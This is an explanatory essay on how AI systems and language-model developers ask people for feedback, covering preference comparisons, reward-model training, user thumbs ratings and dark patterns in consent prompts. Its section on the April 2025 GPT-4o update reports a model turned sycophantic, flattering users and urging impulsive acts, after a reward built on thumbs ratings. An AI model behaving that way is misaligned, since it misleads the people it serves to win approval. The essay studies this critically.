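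The benefit is also hard to measure, because some bits are more useful than others. An assistant may gain one bit from learning whether a user wants her emails signed "Best" or "Regards", and one bit from learning whether she wants bad news softened. The formula gives both the same value, although a mistake about the bad news could lose her a client. In the drink-serving experiment by Wilde and colleagues, the robot learned more from sliders than from choices, yet people were about equally satisfied with the result. A designer can instead measure the benefit as the expected improvement in later drafts, but that requires judging how much each improvement matters to the user, which is often what the assistant is trying to learn.

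### Refusals

The formula counts a refusal only as lost data. Suppose users get tired of comparisons and the share who answer falls from 80% to 50%. At λ = 0.01, the comparison is still worth 0.19, more than the 0.162 for thumbs. The assistant would keep asking for comparisons despite the growing share of refusals, and would switch to thumbs only when more than 57% of its requests went unanswered.

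The formula would not account for why users refused. A user who was in a meeting and a user who never wants to see two drafts again lower *p* equally. The operator can also raise *p* by making the question hard to dismiss, and this would be an improvement under the formula even if users hated it.

Multiplying the seconds by *p* also assumes that people who refuse spend no time on the question. If they read both drafts before deciding not to answer, the assistant should subtract the full time penalty every time. At λ = 0.03, the comparison is then worth 0.8 × 0.53 − 0.03 × 15 = −0.026, so asking does more harm than good. This error is easy to correct, but it is harder to choose a penalty for asking someone again after she has said no. It may be better to treat her refusal as a limit on what the system may do than as another penalty. Some robots ask for permission before they ask a question.

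### Informative questions that mislead

People also infer from a system's questions what it has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that already knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. To learn about height, it shows a person one motion that stays low and stacks the dishes correctly, and another that stays high and doesn't stack them correctly. The robot learns about height from her answer, but the question leads her to think it still doesn't know where to stack the dishes.

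The researchers assume that people judge what a robot knows by what varies between the options. If both motions stack the dishes, people conclude that the robot has learned to stack them. They therefore add a second term to the information gain. This term rewards questions that give people an accurate picture of what the robot has learned, and the designer sets its weight. For example, the robot could show two motions that both stack the dishes correctly, one low throughout and the other high at first.

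In a study with 10 people, the combined rule taught the robot about as well as pure information gain, and people found its questions easier to answer. In a second study, 10 other people could stop teaching as soon as they thought the robot was ready. The robot was usually ready after two to four questions. People who got the purely informative questions never felt confident enough to stop, so they answered all twelve. With the combined rule, they stopped after about six.

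So eight or more of the twelve answers were unnecessary, and people gave them because the robot's questions had misled them. A formula that counts the effort of each question separately doesn't account for these extra answers. If the writing assistant has learned that its user likes informal emails, it should not keep showing her formal ones just to learn what length she prefers. She may conclude that it isn't learning from her answers, and either give up on it or keep correcting a mistake it no longer makes.

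The combined rule has no term for the person's time. Habibian and colleagues prove that as the robot learns, its questions eventually serve only to show what it knows, because it has less and less left to find out. The person is then answering questions that teach the robot nothing. In the study, people could end the session themselves. A system without that option would need a term for their time, or it could tell them that it has finished learning.

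## How do developers of language models ask for feedback, and why?

Developers of language models mostly ask paid annotators to compare answers and ask users to click thumbs up or thumbs down. Comparisons are quick and fairly consistent, but on their own they don't show how much better one answer is, why it is better, or whether either answer is good. Thumbs ratings are easy for users to give, but a developer who trains on them can end up with a model that flatters people. Developers can also learn from what users write and do in normal use. This takes no extra effort, but behaviour is harder to interpret than explicit feedback.

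### Why annotators compare

Comparisons became the standard format through work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train software for goals that nobody could write down as a score, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. People can't easily demonstrate a backflip with a robot's body, but they can recognise a good one. The researchers showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also answer that the clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them. The robot learned to do backflips from people's answers to 900 of these questions, which took them less than an hour.

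The researchers preferred comparisons to scores mainly because people's comparisons were much more consistent. They also tested both formats with a simulated person who never made mistakes. The software still learned much better from comparisons on the robot tasks, so human inconsistency can't explain that result. In the video games, neither format was consistently better. The robot scores probably varied too widely in size to be easy to predict, a problem that comparisons avoid.

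The researchers also considered people's time when choosing the length of the clips. The software learned more from each longer clip but less per frame, and people took a while to understand very short ones. The researchers therefore tried to use the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to length. They also tried to choose informative questions by asking about pairs on which several reward models disagreed, a simple form of active learning, but in some tasks the software learned worse this way than when they asked about random pairs.

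Developers of language models adopted the format for similar reasons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Developers can also derive comparisons from rankings. Shi (2026) describes in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the model on which it built ChatGPT. Annotators ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and the developers split each ranking into pairs. Nine answers make 36 pairs, so an annotator reads nine texts instead of the 72 that 36 separate comparisons would require.

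However, the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers provide less information than 36 separate comparisons. The ranking can carry at most 18.5 bits, and an annotator who misreads one answer may get eight pairs wrong. OpenAI's developers put all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step, which made the model less likely to memorise peculiarities of individual answers.

### How a comparison trains a reward model

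Reward models usually predict choices with 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), the Bradley–Terry formula, where *d* is the difference between two answers' scores. Training works backwards from people's choices to find the scores. For each comparison, the training software calculates a loss:

loss = −ln P(the annotator's choice)

The loss is zero if the model gave the annotator's choice a probability of 100%, and it grows as that probability falls. Suppose the model gives a short draft a score of 1.0 and a long one 0.5. The difference of 0.5 means a predicted probability of 62% that the annotator picks the short draft. The loss is 0.47 if she does and 0.97 if she picks the long one.

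The software then adjusts the model to reduce the loss. The push on the difference between the scores is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the answer the annotator didn't pick. If she picks the short draft, the push is 0.38 and widens the difference a little, and if she picks the long one, the push is 0.62 and narrows it. If 88% of annotators prefer the short draft, the pushes cancel out on average when its score is about two points higher.

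The formula can also handle ties and mistakes. Christiano and colleagues counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip, which moves the two scores closer together, and left out pairs that people couldn't compare. They also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes choose wrongly even when one clip is far better.

Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, though. Adding 100 to every score leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so a reward model can't learn from comparisons alone whether an answer is good. Comparisons can't distinguish two useless answers scored 0 and 1 from two excellent ones scored 100 and 101.

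### What a forced choice loses

Ratings let annotators report that both answers are bad, which they can't do when they have to pick one. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people rate up to four answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They chose the slider partly because developers can turn ratings into rankings but not the reverse. They acknowledge that a slider is more demanding than a choice, adds noise, and makes different people's ratings harder to compare. They also told the models to keep their answers to 50 words, partly to reduce annotators' fatigue.

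A forced choice also turns ties into preferences. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators judged the same 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. In 63% of disagreements between two annotators, one called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, they agreed fairly well. Without the option of a tie, annotators would probably have picked a side at random in some of those cases, and a reward model would have treated their choices as real preferences.

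Strong preferences seem more reliable than weak ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare pairs of answers on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Preferred the same answer again | Approximate information |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) | 0.13 bits |
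| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) | 0.38 bits |

The last column uses the same reasoning as for repeated film ratings and counts a switch to "about the same" as a contradiction. The figures are rough because there were so few people. A "much better" appears to carry about three times as much information as a "slightly better", but a plain comparison gives both the same weight.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that ignoring the strength of preferences can lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has slightly better style on two others. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A may be far more valuable. The paper proves that no training method can always find the model a developer would most prefer if it uses only data on which answer is better. Two developers may give identical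 answers to every comparison but want different models because one cares much more about medical errors. A method that uses only their answers must give both the same model.

This matters because training can improve some answers while making others worse. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples while a model learned from comparisons. The fit to people's choices improved overall but got worse for 27% of the examples. Training therefore made trade-offs between prompts without any information about which prompts mattered more.

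Bradley–Terry scores don't supply this information, because a larger difference in score means only that more people agree. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so the formula gives both improvements a similar value. Most datasets also contain only one judgement per pair, so they don't directly show how many people would agree.

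Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators, for over 25,000 pairs of answers, how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The annotators reported that this took only about 6–10% longer than choosing the better answer. A model trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. Training on the amounts also improved results on Arena-Hard, a separate benchmark. This is better evidence, because the first test favours the model trained in the format being tested.

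Annotators didn't actually have to pay the amounts they named, and a wealthy annotator may name higher sums than a poor one who cares just as much. The researchers correct for differences in wealth by dividing each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, a measure of how widely they vary. This also removes any real difference in how much people care about the answers.

### Do ratings and rankings agree?

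*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether ratings and comparisons agree about which answer is better, using answers from an early language model. Annotators rated answers from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs of them, with the option of calling them equal. The two formats agreed on only 40.6% of 500 pairs, which suggests that ratings are not simply a more detailed version of comparisons.

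| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favoured the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both formats found the answers equal | 13.3% |
| One format found them equal and the other favoured one | 45.0% |
| The formats favoured different answers | 14.2% |

The 40.6% agreement is not much better than the 33% expected by chance from unrelated judgements with the same proportions of ties and choices. But most mismatches involve a tie. Ties are common in the ratings because the scale has only seven points and annotators rated about 80% of answers above 4. Outright reversals make up only 14.2%.

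Annotators also disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's rankings with the majority view of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side had called a tie. Agreement between ratings and rankings, scored the same way, was 63.1%. The formats disagreed about as much as people did within one format, so ordinary inconsistency could explain much of the 2023 result. That result is weaker evidence than the bets, where people who contradicted themselves mostly did so in the same direction.

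The format still seems to have affected what people valued. In one case, annotators who compared two answers favoured the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated the answers marked the denser one down for being dense and for not following the instructions.

The researchers also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the picks with a reference model's answers, the ranking-based picks had a win rate 11.2 percentage points higher than answers chosen at random, and the rating-based picks 5.3 points higher. When people rated the answers instead, the gain was 4.3 points for the ranking-based picks and 5.0 for the rating-based picks. A developer who tested the two models only with comparisons would have overestimated the advantage of training on rankings.

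Knowing which format is right requires a standard independent of both. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) created one in *JudgmentBench* by having Claude Opus 4.6 write responses to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, with different instructions for each level. Practising lawyers then compared pairs of responses or scored them with a rubric, a list of criteria that each add or subtract points.

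| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the intended order | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Single judgements that favoured the intended response | 66.9% | 54.2% |

Comparisons also took less than half as long, even though the lawyers had to read two responses. They may have noticed differences in overall quality that the rubrics didn't cover. Rubrics are still useful because they record what was wrong with a response, which a developer may need to know. The result depends on whether the researchers' instructions produced real differences in quality. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience thought these differences were realistic, but other lawyers might have ordered some of the responses differently.

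Comparisons can be inconsistent too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) finds that even qualified people contradict themselves when they compare complex, high-quality answers. Someone may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. These contradictions will probably become more common as models improve, because annotators will more often have to choose between two good answers.

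### Tools that get more from each answer

Some researchers have changed the interface to get more information from annotators. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows most clearly how this can conflict with ease of use. Ten experts used two tools to teach a simulated robot to hop forwards. The pairwise tool chose which clips they compared, while the groupwise tool let them explore a map of all the clips and choose for themselves. They gave 87% more preferences with the groupwise tool, and the robot ended up hopping better in seven of the ten sessions. Nine experts felt more in control with the groupwise tool, but the pairwise tool was rated easier to use on average. One expert who did unusually well with both tools found the pairs "less cognitively demanding".

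Part of the advantage came from quantity, since one judgement about two groups produces many pairs. In simulations that limited both formats to the same number of pairs, groups picked by the system taught the robot less than ordinary pairs did. Groups picked by a simulated user did at least as well as ordinary pairs, but that user knew the true quality of every clip. For real people, the benefit depends on how well they explore, and exploring also makes the tool harder to use. According to the paper, its map would probably not work for the huge variety of answers a language model can give.

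*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool for comparing long texts. The tool uses a language model to split each answer into short claims, fades the less relevant ones, and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. In a study with 160 people, participants chose the same answer as earlier annotators 66.3% of the time with the tool and 61.6% without it. Each comparison took an average of 18 seconds longer with the tool.

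If the earlier annotators were right, that small gain in accuracy doubles the information per judgment, from about 0.04 to 0.08 bits. People would then provide more information per second with the tool whenever an ordinary comparison takes longer than about 18 seconds. Reading two answers of at least five sentences each would usually take longer than that. But the earlier annotators may have been wrong, and the tool may influence people through the claims it highlights.

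Shi and colleagues did not ask participants to rate their effort. Many commented that the tool helped with complicated answers, while others found it distracting for simple ones. One warned that a person who reads only the claims may miss the overall impression. The researchers likewise consider the tool unsuitable for judging tone, style or coherence, which are what the writing assistant needs to learn about.

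Asking for reasons may be an easier way to learn more. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), people compared imaginary mushrooms with six features, such as colour and smell. If someone prefers one mushroom and mentions only its colour and shape, the method treats the other four features as irrelevant, so swapping any combination of them between the two mushrooms should not change the choice. If the mushrooms differ in all four, one answer yields 16 comparisons.

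In one experiment, 36 people compared mushrooms. Twelve gave only comparisons, 12 also said which mushroom was better on each feature, and 12 did both and described what mattered to them. The reward model learned most accurately from the third group. The second group took longer than the first and reported more difficulty and frustration on a seven-point scale. The third group's time, difficulty and frustration were not significantly higher than the first group's.

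This result is odd, because the third group apparently had to do everything the second did and then write a description as well. With 12 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real increase in effort. The researchers had told participants what made a mushroom tasty, so participants only had to report reasons they had been given. But people can be wrong about their own reasons, as in the study of email assistance by Lai and colleagues. If the user of the writing assistant says she picked a draft because it was short, the system shouldn't treat the draft's tone as irrelevant.

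### Asking people who came for something else

Paid annotators have agreed to spend time judging answers. The lawyers' time in JudgmentBench was worth about $48,500, or $16 per judgement. Users of a chatbot judge answers for free, and they know what they wanted when they wrote the prompt. But they came to get something done, so developers usually ask them for much less feedback than they ask of annotators.

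*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes how OpenAI asked ChatGPT users for feedback in the product's first years. In 2023, users could give an answer a thumbs up or down and add a written comment. If they asked for a new answer, they could say whether it was better, worse or about the same. By May 2024, a thumbs-down brought up a list of possible complaints instead of an open text box, and some users saw two answers side by side and had to say which they preferred.

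In May 2023, the researchers surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, whom they recruited through social media, online forums and a platform for paid research.

| Format | Had used it | Of those, used it at least about half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | 76.0% | 53.3% |
| Rating a new answer | 62.9% | 47.4% |
| Open text | 29.0% | 26.4% |

These figures are weak evidence of how often most people give feedback, because the survey was not representative and the researchers selected the paid participants partly by asking whether they had submitted feedback. Nam and colleagues found that thumbs ratings were rare in the logs they studied from Google developers. The two results are compatible if a few people give most of the feedback, or if people who click once in a long conversation count that as having given feedback.

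Of the ChatGPT users who had given feedback, 95.1% found it easy. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that making feedback this easy narrows participation. Users can judge only one answer at a time, and they can't revise their feedback later or discuss it with others. People who don't use ChatGPT can't take part at all, even if it affects them. OpenAI had asked users to report risks and harms, but people who wrote comments mainly wanted to improve the product's performance. Social and ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives.

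The survey can't show that the interface caused this, because everyone used the same one. People who open a chatbot to fix their code may care more about the code than about AI's effects on society. About 80% of respondents hadn't shared feedback about ChatGPT anywhere else either, though nothing prevented them. But Cooper and Zafiroglu are right that a thumbs up or down can't express some opinions. A teacher who thinks pupils shouldn't use chatbots for homework can't say so by rating an answer, since she doesn't object to any particular answer. Cooper and Zafiroglu would rather have companies discuss the purpose of their models with the public than collect more preferences about outputs.

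The three ways of clicking also require different amounts of effort from the user. Someone who asks for a new answer and then compares it with the first has probably read both, so the comparison takes her little extra time. However, people mostly ask for another answer when they dislike the first, so the developer learns little from these comparisons about prompts the model already handles well. A side-by-side comparison can appear after any prompt, which gives the developer a more varied sample, but the user has to read a second answer she didn't ask for.

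Some users on Reddit and other forums complain that these prompts interrupt them or make them read two long answers, and some admit to picking one without reading both. These are only anecdotes, and people who don't mind the prompts have little reason to post about them. But random picks would weaken the data without lowering the response rate. (Whether such prompts amount to dark patterns is a separate question.)

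### When thumbs taught the wrong lesson

Users' feedback can improve a model. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI used reports of false answers in ChatGPT and annotators' comparisons to make GPT-4 invent fewer facts than its predecessor. But an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, showed that the same kind of feedback can also make a model worse.

OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company said the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update had added a reward based on thumbs up and down from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that users' feedback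 had probably made the problem worse, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer to a user's business plan gets 1.0 from the main reward and 0.2 from a model trained on thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs score counts half as much as the main reward, the honest answer scores higher, 1.10 to 1.05. If they count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.5 to 1.2. The ratings may accurately measure which answer people like at that moment, and collecting more of them would only add to the evidence that people like flattery.

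OpenAI's tests before the release didn't reveal the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The company had no test specifically for sycophancy that could have blocked the release. Some expert testers had remarked that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and these few vague remarks contained a warning that was missing from the much larger amount of simple feedback. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

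OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the episode doesn't prove that thumbs ratings alone caused the sycophancy. Asking people to compare answers might not have prevented it either. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to flattery may also pick the flattering answer out of two, and Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier studies in which training on people's preferences rewarded sycophancy, length and polished style.

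### Learning without asking

A developer can avoid interrupting users by learning from what they do anyway. In the Google logs, usable hints in the developers' own words were far more common than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Suppose a user of the writing assistant replies "No, I need this to sound less angry." A language model can detect the complaint and write a calmer draft. The developer then has a pair of drafts, and the user would probably prefer the calmer one.

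The system has to guess what such messages mean, though. "Can you make it shorter?" may be a complaint about the length or a request for a second version to send to somebody else. A user who says nothing may be satisfied or may have given up. This ambiguity helps explain why follow-up messages are a noisy signal for training. Recording more behaviour helps only somewhat, since Chang and colleagues' predictions from mouse movements and gaze were still wrong more than a third of the time.

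Behaviour is easier to interpret when the user has to accept or reject something. In *Improving Cursor Tab with Online RL* (2025), the makers of the code editor Cursor describe how they trained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In their simplified example, the model gets a reward of 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if she rejects it, and zero if it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is

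0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore learns from users to make a suggestion only when the chance that they will accept it is above 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them. For the same amount of work, programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

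Acceptance is still only a rough measure of quality. A programmer may accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later, or accept code that contains a mistake she hasn't noticed. As with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a system that learns from immediate reactions may get better at producing output that people accept without getting better at helping them.

Observing a user also doesn't show how she would react to something she never sees. If the writing assistant always writes formal emails and its user sends them unchanged, her behavior doesn't show whether she likes formality or just doesn't care enough to edit. To find out, the assistant has to write some emails informally. She doesn't have to answer a question, but she may get a draft that the system predicts she will like less, and she may not know that it is a test.

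## When does pressing people to answer become manipulation?

Operators manipulate people when they get answers by hiding what a question is for or by exploiting a weakness such as fatigue. Openly forcing someone to answer is closer to coercion, which can be just as objectionable. Some pressure does no harm. Laws against deceptive design mostly protect people's money and personal data, so they rarely apply to a prompt that only wastes time.

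### Persuasion and hidden influence

In the 1990s, the Stanford researcher BJ Fogg founded captology, the study of computers as persuasive technology. His strategies include reduction, which makes a behaviour easier, as a one-click thumbs button does, and conditioning, which rewards it, as a badge for every tenth rating would. According to UX Magazine's *Towards an Ethics of Persuasion*, Fogg recommends starting an ethical assessment by listing everyone involved with the technology. For the writing assistant, that list would include later users, who benefit from earlier users' answers.

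In *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander (1999), two members of Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab, proposed eight principles for designers. The best known is a golden rule that designers should never try to persuade others of something they would not consent to be persuaded of themselves. They compare it to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of choosing rules without knowing one's own place in society. Someone who might end up as either the persuader or the persuaded would want persuasion to benefit both.

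The developer of the writing assistant could ask herself whether she would accept thirty comparisons a month from someone else's product. But if she reads fast and enjoys testing software, she may say yes on behalf of users who read slowly and don't enjoy it. The rule can also be too strict. A father who smokes a pack a day might build something to persuade his son to quit, though he would refuse to be persuaded himself. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander treat breaking the rule as a reason for closer scrutiny, and they don't think the father is unethical for doing so.

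Their other principles require designers to tell the truth, respect users' privacy as much as their own, and disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes. Designers need not disclose these if doing so would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal. This exception is a large loophole for anyone who collects feedback, because nearly every company considers it ethical to improve its product, and people may answer differently once they know why the company is asking.

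Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) later made secrecy the central problem. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They consider the damage to autonomy more serious than any financial loss. Their longer article, *Online Manipulation*, discusses cases such as advertising aimed at vulnerable teenagers.

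*What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer, 2021) reviews a dispute over whether manipulation has to be hidden. Philosophers broadly agree that persuasion appeals openly to a person's judgement, coercion uses force or threats, and manipulation subverts the person's decision-making. But some argue that manipulation can be overt, for example when someone offers an irresistible incentive. The dispute matters for pop-ups that keep coming back, because users may give in even though they can see exactly what the pop-up is doing.

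Data make it easier to find people's weaknesses. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use "nudge" to mean something that steers people but leaves them free to choose otherwise. In *'Hypernudge'*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) gives that name to nudges that use large amounts of data to continually adapt to each person. Suppose the writing assistant learns that its user agrees to comparisons mostly late on Fridays, when she is too tired to argue, and starts asking her then. BusyBody used similar data to work out when not to interrupt.

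A system that favours whatever raises the chance of an answer could start asking on Friday afternoons without anyone planning it. Of the 19 definitions of dark patterns that Mathur and colleagues collected, eight refer to the designer's intent, which would be hard to establish in such a case. The Californian definition that Gray (2023) quotes avoids this problem because it applies "regardless of a business's intent".

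### Dark patterns that involve asking

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 for interfaces that trick people into doing things. In *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* (2018), Gray, Kou and colleagues sorted 118 examples into five strategies, all of which could appear in a request for feedback.

| Strategy | What it does | Example from the study | Possible feedback version |
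|---|---|---|---|
| Nagging | Repeatedly interrupts what the user is doing | Instagram asks people to turn on notifications and offers only "Not Now" and "OK" | A rating request that returns after every dismissal |
| Forced action | Demands one action before allowing another | Windows 10 won't shut down without installing a waiting update | A comparison that blocks the next draft |
| Obstruction | Makes an action needlessly hard to discourage it | Stamps.com makes customers phone during business hours to close an account | An off switch buried in the settings |
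| Interface interference | Favours some options through layout, wording or defaults | An installer greys out an option that still works | A large "Rate now" next to a faint "Skip" |
| Sneaking | Hides or delays relevant information | A newspaper advertises a 99-cent price that lasts only four weeks | A quiz that doesn't mention it is collecting data |

Gray and colleagues point out that several of these are Fogg's strategies used against the user. They also note that nagging and forced action can do well in usability tests. A developer who measures only how quickly people get through a prompt, or how many answer it, may therefore see no problem.

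*An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) has since merged ten such lists into a longer one with 64 types. But listing more types doesn't explain what makes a design wrong. Mathur and colleagues found that definitions of dark patterns often don't fit their own examples. Some require deception, for instance, but a nagging pop-up isn't deceptive.

They suggest looking at six attributes instead. A design can burden some choices more than others, remove choices, hide how it influences people, create false beliefs, withhold information, or put one group at a disadvantage. The last attribute could apply to a compulsory comparison even if its designer treats everyone alike, because it takes slow readers longer.

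To judge whether such a design is wrong, Mathur and colleagues offer four tests:

- **Individual welfare:** does the design benefit the designer at the user's expense, in money, privacy or effort?
- **Collective welfare:** does it harm others, for example by weakening competition or trust?
- **Regulatory objectives:** does it undermine the aims of existing law?
- **Individual autonomy:** does it interfere with people's ability to act on their own reasons?

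None of the tests is easy to apply. The welfare test needs a baseline, and people's preferences are unstable and hard to measure. The legal test can only be as good as the law. The autonomy test rules out many designs, including some that leave people better off. People who have learned to distrust pop-ups will also dismiss the honest ones, a harm that the collective test covers and the individual tests miss.

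### How far design changes people's choices

In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) tested several such designs on cookie banners, which ask whether a website may track its visitors. They had 563 Americans install a browser extension that showed banners in six randomly chosen layouts and, when possible, passed the person's choice on to the website. Participants first visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week. The neutral layout showed buttons for settings, "accept all" and "reject all", in that order.

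| Change to the neutral layout | Effect on assigned websites | Effect in ordinary browsing |
|---|---|---|
| "Reject all" moved behind the settings button | Rejections fell by 17.8 points, from 24% | Rejections fell by 9.4 points, from 14% |
| "Accept all" moved behind the settings button | Acceptances fell by 46.4 points, from 65% | Acceptances fell by 42.7 points, from 61% |
| "Accept all" moved to the top | No clear change in acceptances | Acceptances rose by 3.8 points |
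| "Accept all" moved to the top, other buttons greyed out | Acceptances rose by 3.5 points | Acceptances rose by 3.1 points |

An extra click thus prevented about three quarters of the refusals on the assigned websites, while colour and order made little difference. Full acceptances rose by only 8.3 points, and the others who would have refused mostly closed the banner or accepted some cookies. But 52.2% of participants wrongly believed that closing a banner meant refusing, when most American websites treat it as acceptance.

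These people had agreed to install software that monitored their browsing, so they may care less about privacy than most. Hiding a button is also only one tactic. Strahilevitz (2022) reports an experiment in which 11% of people accepted a data protection plan when the offer was plain, 26% when it used mild dark patterns, and 42% when it used aggressive ones. Counting people who left the experiment as refusals lowers the last figure to 37%, which implies that about one in eight of that group left. An operator that looks only at the people who stay will overestimate how well pressure works.

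### Forced, repeated and disguised questions

Suppose the writing assistant shows its user two drafts and won't let her continue until she picks one. This is forced action, and it removes a choice she should have. It isn't manipulation under Susser and colleagues' definition, because it hides nothing. It is objectionable because the operator is using its control over her work to make her do something else. A "Skip" button would remove most of that objection.

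A skip button might also improve the data. Suppose 60 of 100 users would read both drafts and pick the one they prefer 90% of the time, while the other 40 would rather skip. With a skip button, the system gets 60 answers that carry 0.53 bits each, or about 32 bits in total. Without one, the other 40 click at random, and only 74% of all answers match people's preferences. If the system can't tell which answers are random, each carries about 0.17 bits, so all 100 together carry about 17 bits, a little over half as much as with the skip button.

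When a prompt returns after each dismissal, the user can refuse it only temporarily. If she has a 10% chance of giving in each time, she has a 65% chance of having agreed by the tenth prompt (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If agreeing once is enough, as with turning on notifications, the operator could then report that most users had opted in, even though only a tenth would have accepted when first asked.

Whether this counts as manipulation depends on whether manipulation has to be hidden. The pressure is obvious, but it works by wearing people down, not by giving them a reason. Farronato and colleagues compared banners that appeared at most every 10 minutes with banners that appeared at most every hour, and found no sign that the more frequent ones wore people down. However, each banner concerned a new website, so nobody had to refuse the same request twice. Gray and colleagues also describe a Google prompt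 for location data with a small "Don't show again" box. Such an option solves the problem only if people can see it and the operator honours it.

Disguised questions are the clearest case of manipulation. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander describe My Secret Pal, a fictional toy that students invented for an exercise in troubling design. The toy tells children its secrets, the children tell it theirs, and their parents later search the record to decide how to raise them. The motive is good, but the toy works only because the children don't know their parents will have access to what they say.

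The writing assistant could do something similar with a daily puzzle that gives the user points for picking the email that would best calm an angry customer. She thinks the puzzle tests her skill, while the operator is recording her taste. She can stop at any time, but she can't refuse to have her taste recorded if she doesn't know it is happening. The harm would be small if the system used her answers only to improve her own drafts, but much larger if her employer saw them. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander likewise demand closer scrutiny when a technology passes personal information to a third party.

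Rewarding people for answering isn't manipulative in itself. The Gulf War veterans who could earn $40 by answering online knew that they were taking part in a survey and what they would get for it. Some hidden tests also don't deserve the same criticism as the puzzle. If the assistant occasionally writes an informal draft to see how its user reacts, it withholds information from her but doesn't trick her into a decision. Telling her that it sometimes varies the tone to learn what she likes would address most of the concern, and the assistant would probably still learn almost as much.

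### A permission switched on by default

In August 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, asked its consumer users to let it train models on their chats and coding sessions. Wheeler (2025) explains in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that Anthropic had previously used this data for training only if people switched the setting on. Under the new terms, it could use the data unless they switched the setting off.

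Anthropic showed existing users a pop-up that The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* describes as manipulative. It had a large black "Accept" button, a faint "Not now", and a small switch, on by default, that allowed training and sat next to wording about how users could help. Someone who clicked "Accept" to agree to the new terms also allowed training unless she noticed the switch and turned it off. If she allowed training, the company would keep her data for five years instead of 30 days.

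Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gives the company's reasons. The data would help Anthropic detect harmful content more accurately, with fewer false alarms, and make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. The document also stresses that users decide and can change the setting at any time. Users could put off the decision until 8 October (originally 28 September), but after that they could not keep using Claude without choosing.

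Some of the criticism is stronger than the rest. Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* calls the change quiet, though Anthropic announced it publicly, emailed users and showed them the pop-up. It also reports that six leading American developers feed users' inputs back into their models, and some offer no way to opt out. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* calls refusing very easy, since people only had to turn off the switch before accepting. That is true for people who noticed the switch, but The Decoder's concern is about people who missed it.

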